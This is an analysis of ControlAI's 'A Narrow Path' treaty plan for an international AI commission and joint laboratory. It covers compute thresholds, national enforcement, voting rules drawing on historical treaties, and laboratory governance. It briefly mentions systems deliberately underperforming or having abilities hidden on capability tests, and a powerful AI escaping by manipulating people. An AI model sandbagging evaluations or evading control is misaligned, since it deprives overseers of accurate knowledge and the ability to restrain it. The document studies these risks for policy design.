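An early reader objected that monitoring data centres leaves people free to improve algorithms. Lowering the thresholds does not fully answer this objection, because the commission can respond to published improvements but may never hear of secret ones.

ControlAI accepts that controlling facilities is not enough. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a post for the group, Leahy and Alfour reject a ban on new US data centres, partly because people could still build dangerous AI under it. Miotti called computation a very good proxy for capability but wanted other measures alongside it.

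Miotti's best reply to the objection is a test of what AI systems can do. Under the plan's licensing rules, governments would compare AI systems with remote workers, and a system that outperformed them would count as having crossed the compute threshold, however little computation the developer had used. Miotti wanted governments to formalise these tests, building on their new AI safety institutes, and to involve economists in the studies. He preferred real tasks to the usual AI benchmarks, which he thought developers could beat by training on the questions. He expected the first attempts to be imperfect.

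The test would catch an efficient system that a company openly sells. It is much less useful against a secret project, since the developers would not submit their system. Even if they did, they could make it perform badly on purpose. The test may also come too late, as Hausenloy and colleagues feared audits would, because it needs a system that is already capable enough to do the work.

Another possible response is to restrict the research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states restrict certain AI research as well as the scale of training, to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. This addresses the source of the problem, but it would be harder for inspectors to verify because some of the research requires few chips or none.

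*A Narrow Path* proposes banning the use of AIs to improve AIs. Human researchers could still develop better algorithms, but without their fastest tools, so algorithms would improve more slowly if states enforced the ban. The commission would learn from the remote-worker test when its compute limit had become too loose. These measures are reasonable for companies that work in the open, but to detect secret projects, the commission would still have to rely on finding their chips.

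### One commission or several bodies?

The Centre for International Governance Innovation would divide the commission's work further. Its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests five institutions, building on existing ones where possible:

| Task | The Centre's framework | *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|
| Make key political decisions | Council | Commission, for the international limits |
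| Give scientific advice | Commission | Unconfirmed |
| Set standards and monitor them | Agency | Commission |
| Do joint research | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| Settle disputes | Adjudication mechanism | Tribunal |

The two commissions have the same name but different jobs. ControlAI's commission mostly resembles the Centre's agency, with some of the council's authority added.

The Centre's framework could also sort AI into four tiers. Low-risk AI would need no internationally coordinated regulation, and higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common safety standards. Only the joint laboratory could develop and run very high-risk AI. Nobody could develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures were possible. ControlAI's plan would similarly license companies, let a laboratory do more advanced work than they can, and ban superintelligence. Scholefield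 and colleagues propose a simpler system, with a single compute threshold above which development requires rigorous oversight.

Risk-based tiers are closer to what governments care about than a compute threshold (a set number of training operations), but someone has to judge which tier a system belongs in. The threshold needs less judgement and can apply before training begins.

Separating the scientists from the politicians would be most useful when a threshold has to fall. Scientists can estimate how fast algorithms are improving, but how much commercial benefit countries should give up in response is a political decision. If the scientists had their own body, governments would have to ignore an inconvenient estimate openly. Within a single commission, they could press the staff to change it before anyone outside saw it. But a council that waits for advice and then negotiates is slower,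 and delay is harmful if the effective limit triples every year. ControlAI's commission could reduce the risk of political pressure on its staff by publishing its technical estimates before its members decide.

### What if national enforcement fails?

An essay from Apart Research's 2025 sprint on the plan examines how Phase 0 would work in China's political system. Phase 0 concerns national regulators rather than the commission, but the commission would depend on those regulators, and most of the essay's criticisms also apply to the commission.

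Phase 0 requires regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". The participant considers this unrealistic in China, where central government, local officials and companies can all put pressure on a regulator. In one scenario, a Chinese regulator begins by following the treaty and then makes small concessions, such as under-reporting one training run and accepting a test in which a company has hidden a model's abilities. Eventually a laboratory is close to superintelligence. A commission that relied on the regulator's reports would not find out, because the regulator is either unaware or complicit.

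Local governments could cause similar trouble even if Beijing wanted to comply. The essay cites the air-pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, when officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, disabling air-quality monitors and delaying enforcement, until the central government sent its own inspection teams. AI companies and data centres also bring growth and prestige to a region, so local officials would have a motive to protect them.

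In another scenario, a company evades the rules without any official help. Its laboratory trains several models below the compute threshold, partly on grey-market chips, and merges them into a more capable system. Its paperwork shows only legal training runs. The participant thinks this could happen anywhere but is more likely in China, where companies face weaker liability and intense competition.

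The participant would demand competent regulators whose work outsiders can verify, instead of independent ones. The model is China's civil nuclear industry, where the IAEA carries out inspections alongside two Chinese agencies that operate within party-led ministries. An international body could also offer training and equipment to local authorities, which would let its staff observe them without openly accusing them of cheating. The participant is less sure about giving the central government more control, which might improve local enforcement but would also make it easier for Beijing to abandon the rules everywhere if its interests changed.

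The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks, because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, accepts IAEA inspections voluntarily and only at civil facilities that it has offered for inspection. A commission with the same terms could inspect only the data centres that a government offered, which are the least likely to contain a forbidden training run.

These problems are not unique to China. An American regulator could also come under pressure to protect a successful company, and the participant suggests that the United States and its leading AI companies may currently be the bigger obstacle to an agreement. In either country, the commission would need evidence that does not pass through the national regulator, such as data on chip sales and electricity use, and inspections at sites it chooses. Miotti's plan to track computing power and let countries monitor one another would supply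 some of this. It is unconfirmed whether the treaty would let inspectors enter a site that the host government had not declared. This may be the most important missing detail, because the commission depends on national enforcement.

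## Who would belong, and how would votes be counted?

Rules on membership and voting would largely determine what the commission could do to a powerful member. A right to inspect undeclared sites, for example, would achieve little if the government concerned could vote the inspection down. ControlAI's executive summary contains no membership or voting rules, and whether the full plan does is unconfirmed. Other treaties and two later proposals for AI show the options.

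### What ControlAI has settled

| Point | Status in the summary of *A Narrow Path* | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the institutions | Specified | To hold up under rivalry between states and prevent rogue development |
| Basis of cooperation | Specified | Coordination, not one state's dictate |
| US and Chinese membership | Implied | The institutions can hardly contain a rivalry if the rivals stay outside |
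| Wide membership | Implied | Rogue development could happen in any country with enough chips |
| Joining | Left open | How many ratifications start the treaty, and whether members vote on newcomers |
| Leaving | Left open | How much notice a state must give, and whether it may leave while under investigation |
| Seats on a governing board | Left open | Whether any state has a permanent seat |
| Appointments | Left open | Who chooses the commission's head, the laboratory's director and the judges |
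| Majorities | Left open | Whether votes are equal or weighted, and how many a decision needs |
| Vetoes | Left open | Which states have one, and over what |

The full plan may settle any of the points that the summary leaves open.

At the start, the most important rule is which ratifications a treaty needs before it takes effect. Miotti's 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, requires only two, so it could take effect even if neither the United States nor China joined. If a treaty required both to ratify, neither would have to restrain itself before the other, but either could block the treaty.

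*Harnessing AI*, a campaign proposal for a global AI organisation, contains a compromise. Either great power could join at any time, but its participation would be suspended until the other joined too. Smaller states could set up the organisation in the meantime, and early members would get temporary voting advantages. Neither would risk being the only great power to take part, but each could keep the other's participation suspended indefinitely by staying out.

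### What a veto protects

Most international organisations use one of three voting rules. Under unanimity, every member has a veto. Under majority voting, each member has one vote and can be outvoted. Under weighted voting, some members have more votes than others, often because they contribute more money. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) puts the proportions after the Second World War at roughly 45 per cent majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting. Forethought calls the overview a rough note and took much of its information from conversations with language models, so these figures are only a guide.

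The overview uses a distinction from the law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to get enough votes, and exploitation costs are what a member loses when outvoted. Requiring more votes raises decision costs and lowers exploitation costs. Posner and Sykes therefore expect states with similar interests to accept lower voting thresholds than states with very different ones. A commission that included both the United States and China would be deeply divided, so their theory predicts that members would demand vetoes.

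Each government would have good reason to want a veto. Without one, a coalition of competitors could vote to shut down the United States' data centres, and American allies could do the same to China's. A veto would let a government join knowing that it could block any decision it strongly opposed.

But the same veto would let that government block an inspection of its own laboratories. Its rivals would know this before signing, so they would have less reason to trust its promises. A veto that makes joining safer for one state therefore makes its membership less valuable to the others. If both great powers have vetoes, each gives up unrestricted AI development in return for the other's promise, which the commission cannot enforce.

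Delay would also do more harm in an AI commission than in most organisations. A trade body whose members can't agree usually keeps its old tariff. If the commission couldn't agree to lower a compute threshold, the existing threshold would allow more capable AI as algorithms improved, so a member who wanted a looser limit would only have to block a decision.

A treaty's voting rules can give a member a veto even if the treaty contains no explicit one. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, amendments and changes to members' quotas need 85 per cent of the weighted votes. The United States, with more than 15 per cent, is the only member that can block these decisions alone. Because quotas determine votes, it can block changes that would reduce its own voting power. Forethought considers China underrepresented at the IMF today. Voting weights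 based on each country's current share of AI chips could go out of date much faster than weights based on its share of the world economy, and the member with the most to lose from a correction might be able to block it.

### The Baruch Plan and the right to punish

The United States tried to remove the veto from arms control in 1946. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic activities that could lead to a weapon, and license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and the five permanent members of the Security Council would give up their veto only in these cases. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the control system was working.

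Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and the veto would remain.

The Soviet Union had practical reasons to object to Baruch's terms. The United States and its allies could usually count on a majority in the UN of 1946. Without a veto, that majority could have sent inspectors across the Soviet Union and voted to punish it while the United States still had the bomb. The United States feared that if it gave up its bombs and the veto remained, the Soviet Union could build its own and then block any penalty.

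In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. That majority was not enough, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which could also use its Security Council veto to block any proposal to remove that veto. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

The failure had causes beyond the voting rule. The two governments disagreed about the order of disarmament and about foreign inspection, and Stalin already had a bomb programme he was unlikely to abandon. But Dean Acheson, then the American under-secretary of state, thought the punishment clause made things worse. Only the United States was strong enough to punish the Soviet Union, so Moscow would read the clause as an American threat of war.

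Acheson's objection applies to the commission too. Members could vote to punish the United States or China, but that would not make either country stop. At most, the vote would officially establish that a violation occurred and give other governments a common basis for responding. This would still be useful, because governments are unlikely to act together if they disagree about whether there was a violation, but it is much less than Baruch promised.

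### An invented example

Small changes to a voting rule can decide whether a powerful member has a veto. For example, an organisation with ten members might have to decide whether to inspect a data centre in the largest member's territory. Under weighted voting, the largest member has 40 of the 100 votes, the next has 20 and the other eight have 5 each. These numbers are invented and do not represent any country's real share of AI.

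| Rule | Needed for approval | Can the largest member block alone? | Example of a group that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, two thirds | 7 of 10 members | No | Any four members |
| Weighted votes, two thirds | At least 66⅔ of 100 votes | Yes | The largest member alone |
| Weighted votes, simple majority | More than 50 of 100 votes | No | The largest member and any two small ones |

With weighted votes and a two-thirds rule, the largest member can block a decision alone because the other nine have only 60 votes between them. This gives it a veto even if the treaty doesn't mention one. With equal votes, it would need three allies to block a decision.

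Under a simple weighted majority, those 60 votes are enough, so the largest member cannot stop an inspection that all the others support. But if it persuades two small members to vote with it, only 50 votes remain in favour, which is not a majority. A country with the most advanced AI could probably find two governments that wanted access to that AI.

The second-largest member would dislike the weighted two-thirds rule most. It would need three small allies to block an inspection of its own facilities, while the largest member could block an inspection of its facilities by itself. If these two members were the United States and China, the one with fewer votes would be accepting obligations that the other could escape. Small adjustments to the weights would not help much, because any rule that gives only one of them a veto has this defect.

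### MIRI's executive council

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has written two treaty texts with similar aims. One accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the other is a report published in November 2025.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the draft treaty from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency, with voting rules set out in Article III. A conference of all the parties would meet at least once a year to decide overall policy and the budget, with one vote for each state. It would also elect ten of the 15 members of an executive council to two-year terms, with those seats distributed fairly among the world's regions. The other five seats would belong to the permanent members of the UN Security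 Council: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France.

The five permanent members would keep their seats but lose their veto. Each council member would have one vote, and most decisions would need a simple majority, including approval of a challenge inspection, which one state requests because it suspects another of cheating. If all 15 members voted, eight votes would be enough, so the United States could not block an inspection of an American data centre with only the support of the other four permanent members.

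The five permanent members and one elected member could still prevent the council from taking decisions by staying away, because it needs two thirds of its members, or ten, for a quorum. The same six could also block the appointment of the director-general, the agency's chief official, which requires a two-thirds vote. The draft is also unclear about how many votes a challenge inspection needs. It specifies a majority of members "present and voting" for changes to the technical limits, but just "a majority" for challenge inspections. If ten members attended, six votes might be enough or eight might be necessary, and a government facing an inspection would argue for eight.

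The director-general could help with the problem of loosening thresholds by changing a compute threshold immediately, without a vote, if waiting would create a security risk. The change would last 30 days. To keep it, the council would first try for 24 hours to reach a consensus and then vote. The agency could therefore react to a new algorithm within a day, but the old, looser limit would return if the vote failed, including when the council was evenly divided.

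Great powers have accepted a similar arrangement before. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose executive council has no vetoes. Its challenge inspections are even harder to block than MIRI's, because they go ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop them. But no state is publicly known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. Accusing another government is politically risky, and the accused may retaliate with an accusation of its own, so states may not request inspections even when no single state can veto them.

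Giving permanent seats to the victors of the Second World War is harder to justify in a treaty about AI. The IAEA has a better method. Of the 35 seats on its board, 13 go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the member states elect the other 22. An AI commission could similarly reserve seats for the countries with the most computing power and reassign them as the ranking changed.

The November 2025 report is separate from the book draft and longer. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a fifteen-article agreement in a document of more than fifty pages. That agreement's voting rule is unconfirmed, so the 15-seat council can be attributed only to the book draft.

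### Forethought's weighted votes

Forethought proposes an organisation with a different purpose, in which members would jointly develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. They would agree not to train frontier models elsewhere. The proposal is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. Its voting rules are nevertheless among the most specific in this debate.

They draw on Intelsat, an organisation that ran an international satellite network from 1964 to 2001. According to Forethought's overview, the United States could have built such a network alone, but it wanted the goodwill that came with an international one. Members had votes in proportion to their telephone traffic. New members could together hold at most 17 per cent, and the other members' shares shrank proportionally, so the United States would always keep at least 50.5 per cent. But for the most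 important decisions, unless the members agreed unanimously, the United States needed support from others with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes, which meant winning over some Europeans. For certain decisions, such as budgets and satellite launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days. The United States could reach that without any European votes, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions.

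From 1973, new rules limited the United States to 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the network. The board could make important decisions with either two thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three members, whatever their weights. The second option prevented a member with 40 per cent of the votes from blocking a decision alone.

Forethought's proposal for AGI would return to an American majority, with the United States holding 52 per cent of the shares and votes. Another 15 per cent would go to the other founding members, which might be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would receive 10 per cent, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies could buy shares too, but only countries would vote.

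Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Such decisions would include which goals to train into the AI, whether to deploy it, and whether to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). With nine founders, six would have to agree, so any four could block a major decision.

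The United States could also block any major decision, because the other members would have only 48 per cent of the votes. To pass one, it would need the support of more than the minimum of five other founders. All nine founders together would have 67 per cent, just over the two thirds required, so if even one of average size disagreed, the rest would need votes from countries that joined later.

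That protection depends on how the treaty counts shares whose owners cannot vote. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent on sale and the treaty did not count those shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, which is more than two thirds. Only the requirement for six founders to agree would then prevent it from making major decisions alone.

Forethought would use technical safeguards as well as votes to restrain the United States. Half of the project's data centres would be on American soil, where the government could seize them, so every founding government would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that two thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to use the model. This is a sensible precaution, since a country that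 had just obtained AGI might no longer care about losing a vote.

China is a much bigger problem for this design. Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder. China would be encouraged to join later, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier. Even if China bought every available share, it would have only 23 per cent of the votes and could not block anything alone. Joining would mean agreeing to stop its own frontier training while its main rival controlled the only project allowed to continue. Forethought acknowledges that its coalition is less likely to include China than a UN-led project would be, and that this could lead to racing or conflict.

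The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, and in 1971 it helped found a rival satellite organisation, Intersputnik. Two satellite networks could coexist without much danger, but ControlAI's plan assumes that a second, uncontrolled AI programme could be catastrophic.

### Which rule would survive rivalry?

MIRI's book draft fits ControlAI's aim better than Forethought's proposal does. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would each have a seat and equal votes, and neither could protect itself with a veto. Forethought's rule would probably be easier for Washington to accept, but it gives one rival control from the start, which a system designed to survive rivalry can't do.

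The great powers may still be unwilling to accept equal votes without a veto. The treaty could address this by distinguishing decisions that tighten the limits from decisions that loosen them. If the United States or China vetoed an inspection, a violation might continue, whereas vetoing an increase in the compute threshold would only keep the ban in force. Both countries could therefore safely have a veto over raising thresholds, ending the ban or amending the treaty. This would protect each from the outcome it has most reason to fear, which is a coalition led by the other reopening the race on its own terms.

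No country should be able to veto inspections or reductions in the threshold. The great powers might worry that a hostile majority would keep lowering the threshold until their AI industries collapsed. The treaty could address this by letting a majority lower it only as fast as algorithms improve, and requiring American and Chinese consent for faster cuts. Governments would then argue about how fast algorithms were improving, which is another reason to publish the scientists' estimates before a vote.

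The accused state should not take part when the commission votes on a penalty. The UN Charter already requires a Security Council member to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party, but not from votes on enforcement. In the invented example, excluding the largest member would leave 60 votes, and the eight small members could supply the 40 needed for a two-thirds majority by themselves. They might punish a great power for commercial advantage, so the treaty should require a finding from the inspectors before anyone can call the vote.

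If the great powers refused equal votes on inspections, Intelsat's 1973 rules would offer a reasonable compromise. The invented organisation could approve an inspection with either two thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three members. The largest member would keep its 40 votes but could no longer block an inspection alone. It would need three allies, as it would under equal votes with a two-thirds rule.

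A state that loses a vote may still be able to leave. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Miotti's 2023 draft requires six months' notice, which would be ample time for a forbidden training run in a large data centre unless inspectors remained in the country. The treaty should therefore require inspections to continue throughout the notice period and prevent a state from ending an investigation by withdrawing. A great power that had decided to leave might still refuse to let the inspectors in.

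## What would the joint laboratory do, and who would control it?

The member states would run the laboratory jointly. Most other details are unconfirmed, including how powerful a model it could train, who would approve its experiments, who would fund and staff it, and who would receive the results. ControlAI's wider aims rule out some possibilities, and proposals for other international laboratories give an idea of the cost.

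### The mandate

People use the phrase "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, for projects with very different purposes. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists laboratories for AI in general, for beneficial uses, for safety and for frontier AI. A frontier laboratory would build large computing clusters and train models on the path to AGI. Safety researchers can learn a lot from existing models, but a frontier laboratory has to keep building stronger ones, which is hard to reconcile with a treaty that bans superintelligence.

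ControlAI's laboratory seems to serve both purposes to some extent. Somebody would eventually have to build powerful systems to reach the goal of transformative AI under human control. But *A Narrow Path* leaves the research towards that goal to Phase 2, and the laboratory belongs to Phase 1. It is unclear what its staff would work on in the meantime.

The upper limit on its models is unconfirmed too. Bilge's earlier draft treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, shows why the limits matter. His joint laboratory could use 250 times as much computation as an outside developer. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, outsiders could match the laboratory's first models in about five years without breaking their own limit.

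### Who would be in charge?

In November 2024 David Wood chaired a webinar on *A Narrow Path*, with Miotti on the panel, and then published the audience's questions on his blog, dw2. One question quotes a passage from the plan about the governance of Phase 1, which describes an Executive Board "analogous to the UN Security Council". Major member states and supranational organisations would have permanent seats with vetoes, and a Council would elect the other members by a two-thirds majority. If the quotation is accurate, the full plan specifies some of the voting rules that its summary leaves open, and the United States and China would presumably both have vetoes.

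The quotation doesn't show whether the board would govern the laboratory or only the commission. If it governed the laboratory, any major member could veto an experiment, which would encourage caution. But a member that hoped to benefit from an experiment could also veto a decision to stop it. A safer rule would require every permanent member's consent to start a dangerous experiment but let the commission stop one on its own.

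Robert Whitfield of the One World Trust, another panellist, answered the question about vetoes. He thought governments could agree on a treaty with vetoes much sooner than on one without, so he suggested starting with vetoes and later making a stronger agreement, closer to the Baruch Plan. The members with vetoes would then have to agree to give them up.

### One experiment, from application to release

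Suppose a university team in India has designed a language model whose workings engineers can inspect, and wants to test whether the model can match an ordinary one. The test would take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the level at which ControlAI would require a national training licence. The summary of *A Narrow Path* does not define any of the steps that follow, and it is unconfirmed whether the full plan does.

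A team first has to apply to run an experiment. The treaty would need to say whether outsiders may apply, or only the laboratory's staff and scientists nominated by governments. CERN takes proposals from universities all over the world, but its experiments don't produce anything worth stealing.

Under Phase 0, the national regulator would then decide whether the experiment is safe enough. But it might have no power over the laboratory, because host countries normally promise international organisations that officials will not enter their premises without permission. CERN has such agreements with Switzerland and France. The commission should therefore make this decision. If the laboratory's director could approve its experiments, the director would have the conflict of interest that a separate commission should prevent.

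CERN once had to make a similar decision. Before it started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared its collisions would create black holes that might swallow the Earth. A group of physicists, most of them from CERN, concluded there was no danger, mainly because cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions on Earth for billions of years. Reviewers of an AI experiment would have no such natural record to consult.

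If the team gets approval, the laboratory trains the model. Somebody has to watch the training run and have the authority to stop it. The laboratory would presumably need a shutdown procedure, as a licensed company would, but A Narrow Path does not specify who could order a shutdown.

The staff would then test the model for dangerous abilities. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers generally consider such tests an immature science. Rewording a prompt can significantly change the result, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model is not necessarily dangerous because it passes a test for a dangerous ability, although it is probably safe in that respect if it fails. For example, a model may answer biology questions correctly and still be unable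 to help a beginner make a weapon. The treaty would have to specify which results require the laboratory to delete a model.

If the new design works as well as the ordinary one, the laboratory could publish it, share it only with member governments, let members use the model without giving them a copy, or keep everything secret. ControlAI would want developers everywhere to adopt a safer design, but if the design also needed less computation, publishing it would weaken compute limits worldwide. A Narrow Path does not specify who would decide or what each member would receive.

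### Why is the laboratory unlike CERN?

CERN is an attractive model because it has worked for more than 70 years. Chatham House says it was founded in 1954 to pool expertise and resources for fundamental research on a scale no single country could afford. According to Belfield, the rising fixed cost of particle accelerators drove CERN's development, and the builders of AI infrastructure face a similar problem.

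| | CERN | The laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty basis | A convention that came into force in 1954 | The Phase 1 treaty; its provisions on the laboratory are unconfirmed |
| Funding | Member states pay in proportion to national income | Unconfirmed |
| Government | A council in which each member state has one vote | Run jointly by members; possibly a board with vetoes |
| Results | The convention requires CERN to publish them or make them generally available | Unconfirmed |
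| Military work | The convention excludes it | Unconfirmed |

The comparison with CERN works fairly well for funding, but much less well for publication. CERN's announcement of the Higgs boson in 2012 gave no army an advantage, and a collider can't be copied the way a trained AI model can, because the model is a file. Belfield considers frontier AI far more dual-use (having both civilian and military uses) than particle physics, and arguably a strategic asset. A promise to exclude military work would not help much, because an army could use the laboratory's published civilian methods.

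Hausenloy and colleagues compared MAGIC's exclusive role with CERN's exclusive access to its own collider. But CERN has the largest collider only because colliders are so expensive. Any country may build a larger one, so CERN doesn't need inspectors or a global ban.

CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. The physicists who left took no dangerous secrets with them, but an AI laboratory that expelled a great power would send home people who knew how its best models worked.

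*Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, another proposal for an international laboratory, cites CERN but treats the Baruch Plan as the more appropriate inspiration, because AI research should produce exploitable capabilities and large economic benefits within a predictable time. That is a good reason to prefer the Baruch Plan as a model, but the plan is a discouraging precedent because governments never agreed to it.

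### Could it build what the treaty forbids?

Nobody knows how to control superintelligence, and an international organisation would not either. One critic of MAGIC argued that if the compute limit is low enough for the laboratory to exceed safely, countries will want to exceed it for important projects of their own. If the limit is high enough that exceeding it might be catastrophic, the critic argued, the laboratory should not exceed it either.

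The risk depends on how many developers do training runs above the limit. Suppose each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster. A government might accept one such run a year in a careful laboratory. If 50 companies each did one, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 5 per cent a year. Limiting the work to a single laboratory therefore makes sense for small risks. It makes much less sense for superintelligence, because ControlAI thinks one failure could cause human extinction. The laboratory therefore needs an upper limit of its own.

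Wood discusses a more ambitious defence of a single laboratory, which holds that a carefully chosen team should build superintelligence first because a pause can't last as better hardware and software let more groups build it. Wood disagrees because he thinks that narrow AI systems could help inspectors keep up, and that fewer people will want to build superintelligence as they come to understand its dangers and see what safer AI can do for them. He would begin with a worldwide pause and consider handing development to a single body only if the science of intelligence goes well.

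ControlAI could adopt this sequence and keep the laboratory below its upper limit until scientists can predict what larger models would do. The laboratory should not decide whether to raise the limit, because its staff would have spent years preparing to build those models. Wood would also forbid some experiments even in the most secure facility, since a powerful AI might escape by manipulating people or by physical means.

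### Would it have too much power?

The directors of an international laboratory with the world's only advanced AI, or the governments behind them, could use it to dominate everyone else. In an outline from December 2025, Wood calls a version of this the "Oligarch Control Problem" and thinks it deserves as much attention as the problem of controlling AI itself. He worries about the few people who will control systems close to AGI. Even if they aren't bad people, fear of attack or of losing their position could lead them to put their own security first. The directors of a joint laboratory could do the same.

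The webinar's audience had similar worries. One person feared that a few states or individuals would already be entrenched in power by the time Phase 1 was complete. Whitfield replied that once governments had halted progress towards AGI, they could stand up to large technology companies. He may be right about the companies, but a government-owned laboratory would increase the power of governments. Another person asked who the guardians against uncontrolled AI would be, how they would be chosen and whether the public would know their names, but Wood's page lists no answer to that question.

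Spreading the laboratory over several countries would make it harder for one government to seize. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage proposes that countries and companies pool their resources in a single civilian project, which could have several sites. *CERN for AI*, a proposal for a European laboratory by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), would put the researchers in one place and the computers in one to five others. If the researchers' host country took over their building, it would still lack most of the computers. But it might already have a copy of the models, and a few hundred chips can be enough to run a model that took many thousands to train. The laboratory would therefore also have to keep the models out of any single government's reach. Forethought would do this by dividing the models' weights among the founders.

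A low upper limit would also help, because the laboratory's directors would gain little by misusing models that were only slightly better than everyone else's. But the laboratory would then be less useful for finding out how to control more powerful AI, and countries would have less reason to join.

### Could pooled research leak or help members race?

Joint projects have spread dangerous technology before. In the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco to enrich uranium together. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, copied its centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

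Members can also take knowledge home legally. British scientists worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War. The United States stopped sharing nuclear secrets in 1946, but some of those scientists helped Britain build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Likewise, a member of the AI laboratory could send its best researchers, let them learn for a few years and then call them back to a national project.

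The laboratory could try to share only its safety research, but safety research is difficult to separate from other AI research. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on human judgements, partly to make them safer. OpenAI later used a later version of that method to help turn a language model into ChatGPT.

Another approach is to treat the laboratory like a facility for dangerous viruses. A paper summarised by the trade news site PYMNTS in October 2025 models a joint international laboratory's operating rules and decision-making on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which have the strictest containment. It also covers how to prevent leaks and how to respond if the research reveals a threat to global security.

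Wood mentions that such laboratories, though supposedly secure, have a long history of leaks. In December 2003, for example, a scientist in Taipei caught SARS while working in a laboratory of the highest biosafety level. Containing AI may be harder still. An infected scientist eventually becomes ill, which reveals the leak, but a thief can copy a model without removing the original, so the laboratory might not notice for months.

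The objection is therefore sound, but a member that learned the laboratory's methods would still need chips to use them. If the commission tracked chips, a leak would let a cheating state build a forbidden model sooner, but not immediately. The laboratory's research would make the commission's work harder, and the commission should know about new methods early enough to lower the compute limits before those methods spread.

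### What would it cost, and who would work there?

CFG's *Building CERN for AI* puts the cost of a European laboratory at €30–35 billion for its first three years, or about €10–12 billion a year. That is roughly ten times CERN's annual budget, which *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* gives as $1.2 billion. It is still small by industry standards, as Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), which covers a joint project for countries other than the United States and China, also warns that keeping up with the frontier would probably take significantly more investment.

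ControlAI's laboratory might not need to keep up, since the treaty would slow everyone else down. The laboratory's cost would depend mostly on the size of the models it could train. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at 40 per cent of full speed a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that run would cost about $14 million, and one a thousand times larger would cost about $14 billion. Excluding staff pay, CFG's budget would cover many of the smaller runs but only about two of the larger ones.

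The legal basis for the joint laboratory would take longer to arrange than one for a European laboratory. CFG suggests a Joint Undertaking, a type of research partnership that Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union already allows. No equivalent treaty exists for a laboratory that includes the United States and China.

ControlAI's laboratory could recruit from all 100 of the most-cited AI researchers, provided their governments and employers let them go. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative found that 87 of them come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. It thinks these countries could persuade leading researchers to return if they offered an inspiring vision, enough resources and an ethical approach to development. But the figure includes people who left long ago for American companies, so it doesn't show how many would return.

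Hausenloy and colleagues expected MAGIC to attract talent through its reputation, funding and exclusive resources. A ban would help it recruit, because companies could no longer offer the most advanced work, but the security rules would make recruiting harder. CFG wants to give researchers autonomy as well as world-class resources, but scientists in a secret laboratory, unlike most at CERN, might be unable to choose their topics freely, publish their results or discuss them with colleagues in the same laboratory.

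### Should it sell shares and access?

One reader of ControlAI's announcement suggested that the laboratory raise money by selling shares in itself and subscriptions to its models. Customers would use the models over the internet, through an API, without receiving copies. The reader thought this might win over the industry, make the laboratory more productive and shorten a dangerous arms race.

Selling shares would bring in private money, and companies that owned part of the laboratory might lobby less against the treaty. But selling shares would also give people who profit from powerful models a stake in the laboratory's decisions. Suppose a new model would earn $5 billion a year, and the safety staff want to study it for another two years. Shareholders would lose $10 billion in revenue by waiting, while the risk of releasing the model early would fall mostly on everyone else. Shares without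 votes would reduce this pressure but not remove it, because the laboratory would still need investors for its next project.

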